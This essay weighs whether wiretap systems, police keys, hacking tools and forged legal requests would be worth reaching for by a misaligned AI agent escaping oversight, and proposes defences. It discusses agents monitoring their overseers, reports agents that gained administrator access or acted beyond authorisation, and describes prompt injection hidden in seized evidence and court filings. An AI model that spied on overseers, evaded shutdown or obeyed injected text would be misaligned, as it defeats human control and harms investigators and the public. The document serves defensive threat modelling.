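Nobody has reported an AI agent entering a wiretap system, a store of police keys or a police portal, so any judgement of their value to an agent has to start from what such access provides. It seems especially valuable in one fairly narrow case, when authorities are already pursuing an agent that is running outside its developer's computers. The agent could find out what investigators know about it, which it could hardly learn elsewhere. An agent still under its developer's oversight, or one that needed money or computing power, would usually gain more from ordinary stolen passwords.

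### What "especially valuable" means

Almost any system that holds private data is worth something to an intruder, so lawful access is especially valuable to an agent only if its net value for a given aim is higher than that of the best ordinary route to the same aim. The net value of a route can be written as pV − C − qL, where p is the chance that the route works, V is what success would be worth, C is the effort, q is the chance that somebody notices, and L is what the agent would lose if they did.

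Suppose stolen passwords work half the time and attacks on an interception system work one time in twenty. If the effort and risk are equal, the interception system is the better choice only if success there is worth more than ten times as much. Nobody has real figures for any of these.

A human intruder risks prison, while an agent risks being shut down, retrained or cut off from its accounts. A closely watched agent could lose everything through one clumsy attempt, but an agent that nobody controls would lose much less. The agents in the 2026 incidents showed little sign of weighing such losses, so the formula describes what an agent stands to gain and does not predict what it will do.

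### Published threat models of runaway agents

The claim is mostly inference, since no published threat model appears to include it. Work on runaway agents focuses on what an AI system can do and the money and computers it would need.

The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, does not mention lawful access. It gives three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, which resources the AI can reach and what permissions it has. A carrier's wiretap system would fit this description, but so would a power grid or a bank. The chapter also lists the lack of detailed threat modelling as an evidence gap, so the omission does not mean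 that experts considered lawful access and dismissed it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, drew eight properties from earlier threat models, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. All eight are traits of the AI system, so such a list cannot show which outside systems would be most valuable to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is slightly more relevant, because its list of relevant capabilities includes evading oversight, conducting cyberattacks, and earning or seizing money and computing power. An agent might use lawful access to do these things, but it might also do them without it.

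METR's 2024 work on "rogue replication" considered agents that spread outside anyone's control and fund their own computing, for example through online scams. Its 2026 report covers "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside an AI company without its permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a possible motive that doesn't assume any wish for power: developers train models to solve hard problems aggressively, and more computing power helps with that. In both cases the agent needs computers, which phone calls and police records would not supply.

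Researchers at RAND have studied how governments might respond to a loss of control over AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Gruetzemacher (2026) lists in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* the infrastructure that a response would have to target: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supplies. Wiretap systems are parts of networks, but Gruetzemacher is concerned with what an AI system needs to keep running, which does not include a wiretap.

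The closest published version of this claim is in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. The paper warns that this body would become "a high-value target" for human attackers, and potentially for AI systems that tend to preserve themselves. The same reasoning applies to police surveillance systems to the extent that police use them to pursue AI agents, though the paper does not make that extension. Its argument rests on interviews with 14 experts and on existing research, because Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case.

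### Four properties that support the claim

A carrier's interception system can copy any subscriber's calls, so someone who controls it does not have to break into each person's phone. This saves more work when there are more people to monitor. A spy agency may have thousands of targets, whereas an AI agent's overseers might be a few dozen engineers and managers whose employer keeps most of what they write in a handful of its own systems. Access to every subscriber's calls would be more useful to the agent if outside agencies became involved and it was no longer clear whose communications mattered.

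Lawful access also hides surveillance from its target. If an agent tapped its overseers' communications this way, nothing on their phones or office computers would reveal the tap. But if the agent ran on its developer's servers, its actions to reach the carrier could still be discovered there, provided that the developer kept logs and somebody read them. Concealment from the target is therefore much more useful to an agent that has already left its developer's computers.

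The third property, knowledge of who is under investigation, best supports the claim because few other sources provide it. Money and passwords are available in many places, but only investigators and the companies that answer their orders know which people or accounts the authorities are investigating.

Finally, people obey legal authority. A company hands over data because a request appears to come from the police. Without that appearance, an agent would have to deceive the staff in some other way or break in. However, a carrier that believes it is answering a detective will provide records but will not let the detective use its servers.

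### Escaping oversight

Developers watch an agent through logs, monitors and account controls on their own computers or a cloud provider's, which a telephone tap does not reach. A tap on an internet line would capture some of the traffic, but connections to company servers are normally encrypted. An agent using a lawful access system would therefore get mostly phone calls, text messages and records of who contacted whom.

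Lawful access mechanisms could reveal something about oversight to an agent without giving it any power over that oversight. Advance notice of a shutdown may be useful, but the people planning it still control the accounts and the machines. OpenAI's agents came much closer to the means of oversight in July 2026, when they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An agent with that kind of access would have little reason to go through a phone company, and it might find the engineers' written plans on the same network.

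Phone calls become more important once the overseers suspect something. Staff who no longer trust their own network may switch to their phones, and they may need to talk to officials, cloud providers and other AI companies that share no internal system with them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises from 2025 that tested a similar situation. Analysts and current and former officials played the president's national security advisers during a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Many participants thought the country would need secure communications and backup systems. The fictional attack was far worse than anything on record, but secure communications would also matter in a smaller incident in which a few organisations have to coordinate quickly.

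Data from investigators would matter only under stricter conditions. The agent would have to be operating outside its developer's control, and authorities would have to be pursuing it by legal means that left records. It would also need something it could still protect, such as an account that investigators had not yet closed. The agent could then search a stolen list of targets for its own accounts, as a spy agency can search one for its own people. An ordinary theft would not reveal which of its accounts were targets.

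The likelihood of these conditions is uncertain. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their judgement is out of date, since it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports more recent results but still describes extra barriers for an agent acting on its own initiative. A leading model would have to copy or recreate its own weights, the huge files of numbers that make up the model, and then find specialised hardware to run them on. According to Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expects rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. However, an agent entrenched inside one company would still be some way from being able to evade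 shutdown on the open internet.

The answer is different if someone gives an agent lawful access as part of its job, such as processing court orders for a carrier or sorting intercepted messages for a police force. The agent would not need to break in, and its activity would look normal. Bollinger and colleagues describe a general threat of this type, in which an institution legitimately deploys an agent that then goes beyond its intended limits. They consider it the more urgent of their two threat models because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. Even an agent with no aim of escaping oversight might copy or search data that no judge had authorised, if it took shortcuts like those in the 2026 incidents to finish a task.

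### Money and computing power

An AI agent trying to gather resources would gain less from lawful access than from ordinary crime. A stolen password for a payment account or a cloud service provides money or computing power almost directly. An intercepted conversation has to contain something valuable, which somebody then has to turn into money. Most conversations contain nothing valuable, and a record of who called whom is even less likely to contain anything that is.

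Text messages are a partial exception because some services send login codes by text. In December 2024, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised people at high risk to stop using such codes. But criminals already obtain login codes by deceiving their victims, without controlling a carrier, so the interception system is a harder way to get them.

An agent may be able to get computing power without theft. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it might not need to copy its weights or acquire its own hardware if it could keep buying access to a commercial model, which is possible under a pseudonym. It would still have to pay and pass the provider's checks. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models could not reliably pass identity checks when seeking cloud computing. Criminals sell, in bulk, personal information that helps with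 such checks, whereas an impostor sending requests to companies has to name each person in turn.

Mythos 5's failed search for money during Anthropic's tests fits this comparison, since a free service turned out to meet its need. One case is weak evidence about other agents, but it suggests that an agent's cheapest option may be to reduce the amount of money it needs.

### How the four kinds of access differ

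A wiretap system mainly yields information about people, which is most useful while it is fresh. The system's value to an agent depends on whether the agent has people to watch and a reason to act on what they say. The carrier that houses the equipment may also notice changes to it, so the risk of discovery lasts as long as the tap does.

A stolen decryption key carries less risk of discovery after the theft, but it is of little use without the encrypted data or, in some schemes, the phone itself. A key that opened encrypted messages in transit would be more useful, because the staff of AI companies and government agencies use messaging apps for conversations they would not hold over an ordinary phone line. No large messaging service is known to hold such a key for police. If governments required one, the special value of lawful access would increase considerably for every kind of intruder.

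Hacking tools are useful for the widest range of aims, including theft. Criminals used the Coruna kit, for example, to steal cryptocurrency. Little of this value comes from the tools' lawful purpose, since an exploit would work just as well if its maker had sold it to a criminal. A police stockpile is therefore attractive mainly because someone has already paid experts to fill it.

False legal requests need the least technical skill, but a person has to accept them. Gruetzemacher cites work at RAND by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who suggest designing security so that even a very capable AI system has to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. False requests to a careful company already carry that risk, because each one gives a reviewer another chance to check.

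The table gives the resulting judgements for a person who directs agents and for a misaligned agent.

| Kind of access | Person directing agents | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap systems | High value to a spy agency, low to most thieves | Low under its developer's oversight, higher if outside authorities are pursuing it |
| Keys held for police | High value to anyone who can also collect the encrypted data | Low at present, much higher if a key opened its overseers' messages |
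| Hacking tools | High value to both spies and thieves | Useful for many aims, but less so if it can find flaws itself |
| Legal requests | High value to someone looking for a particular person | Usually low, because each request risks exposure |

The two columns differ mostly because a person who directs an agent gives it a purpose. A foreign intelligence service already has a use for intercepted calls, and agents would make them less work to get. Agents might also let groups do this work that could not previously afford the specialists. The person can choose an open-weight model that no developer monitors, so discovery of the agent may do the person little harm as long as nobody traces it back. A misaligned agent would need an aim that lawful access happened to serve, and the aims seen so far have mostly been to finish exercises or collect credentials.

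Some cases don't fit neatly into one column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less control would be better. Such a person could have good reason to eavesdrop on an AI company's staff, and might give an agent the human help it lacks. Nobody knows how many people have this motive or whether they could successfully direct a capable system.

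### Easier targets, rare knowledge and the danger from states

A serious objection to the claim is that easier targets exist. In the UK test, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presents as part of a growing problem of control, agents relied on ordinary online accounts. A supporter can reply that an easier target may not contain what the agent needs, since stolen passwords will not normally show whom the police are investigating. This reply applies to that kind of knowledge, but not to money or computing power. It is also weak for information about the agent's own oversight, because the developer's systems hold better information about that than a phone company does.

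Another objection is that interception systems require rare knowledge, as the Athens exchanges did. This objection is weaker for AI, because a model can draw on far more technical documentation than one engineer could read. Salt Typhoon also made considerable progress using common internet routers. But an intruder still needs to know how a particular carrier has configured its systems, and has few chances to practise on a working exchange. Even the Athens intruders gave themselves away with a faulty update. AI probably helps most with widely used, publicly documented products and least with old or heavily customised ones.

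Another fair objection is that states are the more immediate danger. They have already broken into wiretap systems, they have a steady use for what they collect, and they can now use AI agents too. Focusing on a hypothetical misaligned agent could distract carriers from the intruders they actually face. One reply is that most protections for a wiretap system work regardless of who is attacking, so carriers would not have to choose. That is largely true of carriers' spending, but AI developers do have to choose, and a developer worried about its own agents would do more good by improving its logs and account controls than by focusing on telephone exchanges.

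The objection is right that states are a greater danger than AI agents today. Whether lawful access would be valuable to an agent later depends on what police systems hold and whether agents can operate outside their developers' control, and both could change within the working life of a wiretap system.

### Lawful access as a way to investigate agents

Authorities may also need lawful access themselves, to find out what a runaway agent is doing. In RAND's exercises, run four times from spring 2025, participants first had to respond to the cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. They favoured very different measures depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI system, and some of these were incompatible. If China was responsible, they saw a need to deter it from acting elsewhere, for example against Taiwan, but if an AI system was responsible, they wanted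 to cooperate quickly with China to stop the agents from spreading.

Participants also recognised that the government could observe little of an AI system's behaviour directly and would depend on information from the owners and operators of the affected networks. An exercise cannot show how investigators would perform in a real crisis, but the dependence on private companies seems realistic. UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all reconstructed the 2026 incidents from their own records. An agent running on rented computers in several countries would leave traces with companies unconnected to its developer.

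Bollinger and colleagues similarly think the most telling traces would be in cloud providers' logs, billing records, data on the use of AI services, and records of network traffic. They doubt that companies will share these voluntarily and think regulation is the only realistic way to get them in the long run. They consider traffic to the companies that run advanced models especially promising, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact it for every step of its reasoning. Monitoring this traffic would not help against an agent running entirely on its own hardware.

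A conventional wiretap would be much less useful against a runaway agent. Investigators tap a suspect's phone largely to hear the suspect talk to associates, and Bollinger and colleagues note that a runaway agent has no such human network to trace. Tapping might still help if a person was directing the agent or if the agent was talking to people it had deceived. But the need to investigate agents mainly supports access to stored records and traffic data, and gives little support to a master key for private messages.

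The law may be hard to apply to such an investigation. The probable-cause test for a US wiretap concerns an individual's offence, and it is unclear how a judge would apply it to an agent that nobody had directed. This problem might arise only later in an investigation, because investigators would often have reason to suspect a person at the start. Since 2001, US law has also allowed investigators to intercept an intruder's communications on a computer without a court order if the computer's owner consents. The law defines the intruder as a person, so it is unclear whether this provision covers an agent. Still, consent could meet much of the practical need, because a company whose computers an agent has entered will usually want the investigators' help.

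Speed could be a harder problem than legal wording. Somani and colleagues' warning about containment implies that even a few days' delay may matter, and a request to a foreign company can take longer. Emergency requests are faster, but criminals who pose as police could also cite an AI incident to justify fake ones.

M M and Bailker propose building lawful access into multi-agent AI systems. Their technical disclosure divides the work so that no single agent can authorise, collect, analyse and report intelligence all by itself. Separate roles would make it harder for one faulty or dishonest component to misuse the data. However, Ericsson also divided its interception product this way, and the Athens intruders operated the copying part directly. A collecting function inside an AI system would need protection against the same kind of misuse, including by the agents it was meant to observe.

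Investigating agents this way would also make police systems more valuable to them. A carrier's wiretap records today contain nothing about a runaway agent, because no police force is known to be tracking one. Once investigators began sending requests, the requests would show which accounts and computers they had identified, and the agent would have a reason to seek those records. Bollinger and colleagues see the same problem with their proposed monitoring body, and they want protection from attack to be a basic design requirement from the start.

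## What should threat models include, and which defences follow?

Most protections for a wiretap system work against any intruder, so adding AI agents to the threat model mainly changes which protections are urgent and which old assumptions are still safe. None of the usual defences is enough alone, but each addresses a failure that has already happened.

### What AI agents change

In May the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported a UK AISI estimate that autonomous hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace it would grow about sixfold in a year, so a carrier that reviews its threat model annually would be planning for much weaker agents than it faced. Detection also needs to be faster. In UK AISI's July 2026 test, the agents acted against outsiders for three days before staff noticed.

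AI is also making expert work faster. The security company Mandiant used an AI system to find more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation, according to an August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Mandiant was working for the defenders, but an intruder could use a similar system to find flaws to exploit.

Agents can also make many attempts at once, and how much this helps them depends on how defenders respond to the failures. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding and a 1 percent chance of failing and being noticed. If the targets never warn each other, 500 attempts have about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Halving the chance of success per attempt lowers that only to 71 percent. But if the first noticed failure leads everyone to block the attacker, the chance of a success falls to about one in three, however many attempts the attacker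 had planned. These numbers are invented, and real warnings work less reliably, but the example suggests that sharing alerts can be worth more than making each target slightly harder to enter.

The threat of prosecution does little to deter a misaligned agent. This weakens defences that work partly by deterrence, such as penalties for illegal wiretapping and audits that find the culprit months later. Controls that block an action or cut off an account work without deterring anyone.

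Carriers should rely less on their equipment being obscure, at least where the technical documentation is public. Matt Blaze also proposed in his 2025 testimony that wiretap functions be off by default, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog. This would have suited Vodafone Greece, which had a wiretap function it did not use. The reader objected that, unlike cutting a wire, switching off software leaves the function there for an intruder to turn on.

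A police agency has to protect its email accounts as carefully as its evidence, because an intruder can use those accounts to obtain data from companies around the world. A maker of hacking tools has to think about insiders. Peter Williams stole from Trenchant while he was a trusted manager there, and an AI agent that writes exploits for a vendor may have similar access to the vendor's most valuable files. The vendor could limit each agent to one project.

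An AI developer has to consider that its own agents might break into other organisations' systems. It also receives police requests for its users' data, and its records of those requests are like a smaller version of the list that Chinese hackers reportedly sought at Google. After the intrusion into OpenAI's research cluster, a developer would be wise to keep such records on systems its agents cannot reach.

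### Separate logs and a second approval

In Athens, the command logs expired too soon and the intruders' software hid the taps from the exchange's own records. A log on a separate computer, under different administrators, would have reduced both problems. Such a log requires storage and, more importantly, people's time to read it. It also creates another list of surveillance targets, but a carrier can reduce that danger by logging a reference number for each court order instead of the target's phone number.

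A separate log records only what reaches it, including any false information from the exchange, so the carrier also needs an independent measurement, such as a count of the copied calls leaving the exchange. AI developers have a similar problem when they rely on an agent's written reasoning, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

Requiring two people to approve each tap or disclosure guards against a single reviewer's mistake, like that of the Verizon reviewer who apparently accepted a false warrant. It also makes theft by one employee harder. However, it adds delay, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. Verizon receives about 190 emergency requests a day, so a five-minute second check of each would take about 16 hours of staff time daily. Verizon can staff that, but a small carrier may have only one qualified person on duty at night.

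Two reviewers can still be fooled by the same forged document, and an intruder who operates the copying function directly bypasses both. Replacing one reviewer with an AI agent would save time, but the agent might add little independent scrutiny, especially if the other reviewer came to rely on its judgement. Approval by two copies of the same model should not count as two approvals. In the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's agents treated a "GO" message from another agent as authorisation.

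### Less stored data, and checks on who is asking

The FBI system that intruders entered through a third party in 2026 held data that companies had returned under legal orders. The intruders could not have stolen data that the bureau had already deleted. Deletion would also have kept investigation files off the second-hand Cellebrite devices on which they were found. But investigators may need the data for an old case, and defendants may need it to challenge the evidence. The wiretap records that courts must keep cannot be deleted.

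In the Athens case, Vodafone lost evidence about the intruders because its retention periods were short, so a carrier should keep its audit logs longer than its copies of customers' communications. Even a strict deletion policy leaves current investigations exposed, which are the ones a spy or a fugitive AI agent would most want to know about.

To guard against police impersonation, a company can check who sent a request by calling the agency back and by asking officers to log in with a physical security key. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) recommends such keys to people at high risk because they resist phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a login. The guidance does not cover police portals, but the keys would have the same advantage there, since a stolen password would no longer be enough to log in. The burden would be greatest for small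 and foreign police forces, which would have to buy keys and keep a list of authorised officers up to date.

Callbacks and keys do not stop a real officer from making an improper request. They also do little if an intruder controls the officer's computer while the officer is logged in.

### The advice to use encrypted messaging

End-to-end encryption protects the content of a call or message even when an intruder controls the carrier's equipment, as happened in Athens. On 3 December 2024, less than three weeks after confirming that Salt Typhoon had obtained private communications, FBI and CISA officials warned against unencrypted calls and texts. CISA's Jeff Greene said "Encryption is your friend", according to Cooley's *Federal Law Enforcement Recommends Encrypted and Ephemeral Messaging* (2025).

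CISA followed on 18 December with guidance meant mainly for senior people in government and politics. It advised them to assume that all their mobile communications were at risk. Its first recommendation was to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications", for example through Signal.

The FBI's endorsement was narrower. Duane Morris' *Government Agencies Send Mixed Messages on Ephemeral Messaging* (2024) notes that a bureau official recommended "responsibly managed encryption". The FBI has long used similar wording for encryption that still permits access under a court order, so the advice did not settle the dispute over keys. But the government still responded to an unsafe carrier network by recommending a kind of service that the carrier cannot tap.

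Much of the burden of encrypted messaging apps falls on investigators, who could read almost none of the encrypted messages they encountered in wiretaps in 2025. Duane Morris points out that other government statements discourage companies from using these apps for work, partly because the apps can automatically delete messages that the company has a duty to keep.

Encryption does not hide who is talking to whom, and CISA tells users to check how much of this data an app collects. Encryption also does not help once someone has broken into the phone. An AI developer's staff might want to move to an encrypted app if they suspected the company's own agents. CISA's guidance mentions Slack and Microsoft Teams as secure platforms that an organisation may already use, but employers can often retrieve messages from such services, so these platforms would give less protection against an agent with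 administrator access.

### Fast repair and the reversed telecom ruling

Salt Typhoon used publicly known flaws, so prompt patching could have closed at least some of its routes into carriers. Patching takes skilled staff, and updating a live network can interrupt service. Cantwell's letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cites reports that carriers had taken few protective steps because of the cost. Even prompt patching doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords or flaws that nobody has reported.

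AI is giving software maintainers more flaws to fix. By July 2026, Project Glasswing had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to that month's *Policy Pulse* (2026). About 91 percent of those checked were real. The newsletter says the reports are overwhelming maintainers, who have to write each fix before anyone can install it.

The FCC briefly made basic security a legal duty. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, it ruled that section 105 of CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty unless they changed default passwords, required a second proof of identity at login and limited access by job role. It added that carriers that failed to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty. The duty covered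 the whole company, because an intruder can enter through an office computer or a supplier and then move to the surveillance systems.

Three trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and on 20 November 2025 it voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling. It also withdrew proposed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to adopt security plans.

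The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives the majority's reasons. Section 105 refers to interception within a carrier's "switching premises", which the majority did not think could mean the carrier's entire network. Courts have limited "interception" to capturing communications as they travel, so the section would not cover stored data. The majority also said the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which normally require public comment.

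The majority also considered the ruling bad policy because it applied one vague standard to every carrier, large or small, and did not say which flaws to fix first. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to speed up repairs, review access controls and search harder for intruders. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations welcomed the rescission, saying it would let companies respond with more agility.

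The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, replied that cooperation "is not a substitute for obligation". Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, argued that section 105 places a security duty on carriers because it says a tap may be activated only with lawful authorisation. If the January ruling was unclear, the FCC could have improved it after public comment, as Gomez had proposed, but the majority declined. The majority had also listed security requirements that carriers already faced under other laws, but Gomez pointed out that none of these had dealt with the flaws Salt Typhoon used.

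The majority's reading of "switching premises" is plausible, but its policy argument is weaker. The majority wrote in its own order that the hackers exploited known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", which the January ruling addressed. The carriers' promises may be sincere, but they apply only "where practical and commensurate with the risk", and the order gives outsiders no way to check them. A legal duty would also have needed inspections. The rescission leaves in place CALEA's older rules on who may activate a tap.

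### Rules on secret flaws and commercial hacking tools

A carrier cannot fix a flaw that a government is keeping secret. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the National Security Council oversees, to decide which flaws to disclose. They weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the harm if someone else finds it. The process was classified until the White House published a charter for it in 2017, as Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reported.

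The charter allows agreements with suppliers that restrict disclosure. This is a large gap for police hacking, because an agency that buys a finished tool may never learn which flaws it uses. The FBI gave that reason in 2016 for not putting the San Bernardino iPhone tool through the process.

The security company Rapid7 called in 2026 for an update to the process as part of a wider set of proposals on AI and software flaws. There is a good case for an update because AI may make it much more common for outsiders to find the flaws that agencies keep secret. Keeping them secret looked fairly safe when RAND estimated that outsiders seldom found the same ones. If that changes, an agency that keeps a flaw for years would be more likely to leave the public exposed to someone who had found it independently.

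On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI has found. It uses advanced AI to sort reports and coordinate checks on them so that companies can issue fixes sooner, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Wiley's alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider liability and confidentiality before they join. Gold Eagle could help with the volume of reports, but it does not require an agency to disclose a flaw it wants to use.

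The main international effort on commercial hacking tools is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. Its non-binding code for governments followed in April 2025, and 27 countries have signed it. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) predicts that AI will probably make intrusion tools more available and harder to regulate. It encourages governments and companies to secure their tools against leaks, and to discourage former government hackers from misusing their skills. Both measures are directly relevant to thefts like Williams's.

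Guidelines for companies, which followed on 11 November 2026, ask firms to vet customers, build in technical safeguards and stop sales when serious misuse is a credible risk. Fourteen of the 43 countries represented at the conference endorsed them, including the United States. Martin (2026) explains in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that there are no penalties, so pressure has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

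Human rights groups wanted to go further and had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a maker disable a tool remotely (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). A kill switch would help against a customer who misuses a product, but probably less against a thief who has the source code and can remove the switch.

Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, do not take part in the process. The article also quotes the legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who fears that the process makes spyware seem normal. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) describes a study that found little evidence that the countries that signed the 2025 code had changed their behaviour.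 The company guidelines are too new to judge.

### AI agents that handle evidence

Police already use AI agents on seized phones and on data obtained through warrants. Cellebrite sells a product called Genesis that searches phone extractions, recorded jail calls and the records companies return under a warrant. More than 800 people at 300 agencies used it on real cases during a trial that began in March 2026, according to Forensic Focus' *Cellebrite Launches The New Age Of Investigations With Genesis, Now Generally Available* (2026). One sheriff's office said it identified 16 previously unknown victims in 15 minutes, work it estimated would have taken two weeks by hand. The vendor chose this example, but it shows why agencies would want the product. In March, Cellebrite (2026) also released Guardian Investigate, in which investigators and AI agents work together on case files across departments.

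According to Cellebrite, Genesis has several safeguards: it links each finding to the original evidence, does not search the internet, does not alter what investigators upload, and lets them restrict a search to the terms of their warrant. Restricting searches this way could make them narrower than a manual search of a phone, provided that the software interprets the warrant correctly.

The evidence itself can mislead such an agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, and it cannot always distinguish them. If a suspect's email contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it. Kim, Kim and Min (2026) call this "evidence-borne prompt injection" and designed a controlled experiment to measure it in models that sort emails, texts and notes for investigators. The forensic company Paraben warns that hostile text could make a model ignore its rules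 or leak data. Seized files often contain working passwords, so a leak could also compromise systems unconnected to the case.

People have already hidden text in court filings to influence any AI that reads them. Ifrah Law describes a Connecticut case, in which the judge sanctioned the litigant, and a similar one in Brazil. Both courts noticed the text before it affected the outcome, but a short filing is much easier to check than a phone holding hundreds of thousands of messages.

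Links to the original evidence help an investigator check what the agent reported, but not what it left out. A suspect would usually gain more from an omission than from a false finding. To find omissions, investigators could search a sample of the material by other means and compare the results, though this would take some of the time the agent saved.

Defenders can also use prompt injection against attacking agents. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, quotes a report that researchers at Tracebit placed a request that AI models are trained to refuse beside stored passwords and keys. The request often made an attacking agent stop. This defence takes little effort, but it may not work on a model whose safety training has been removed.

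The danger depends mostly on what an agent can do after reading hostile text. An agent that only summarises one case can mislead its investigator. If a carrier let an agent activate taps, or a technology company let one release users' data, similar text might lead to surveillance that no judge approved. An agent that reads outside material should therefore not be able to start a tap or send data, and a person should compare each action with the original order.

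### AI developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections they would then add. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets one threshold at a model that can automate whole cyberattacks against "reasonably hardened targets". That wording would include a carrier's wiretap system but does not name it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also defines its thresholds by what a model can do, not by the systems it might attack.

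General hacking tests are a sensible way to measure hacking ability. A model that can break into a well-defended bank can probably also break into a carrier, and a test built around wiretap equipment might teach the model skills that few people have. But general tests do not measure how an agent would behave if a carrier or police force gave it lawful access as part of its job.

A developer could use invented court orders and fictional customers to test whether an agent copies more data than an order allows. The test would require no hacking. The developer would give the agent a task that was easier to finish by exceeding the order, and record how often it did so. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because the model might behave well only because it detected a test.
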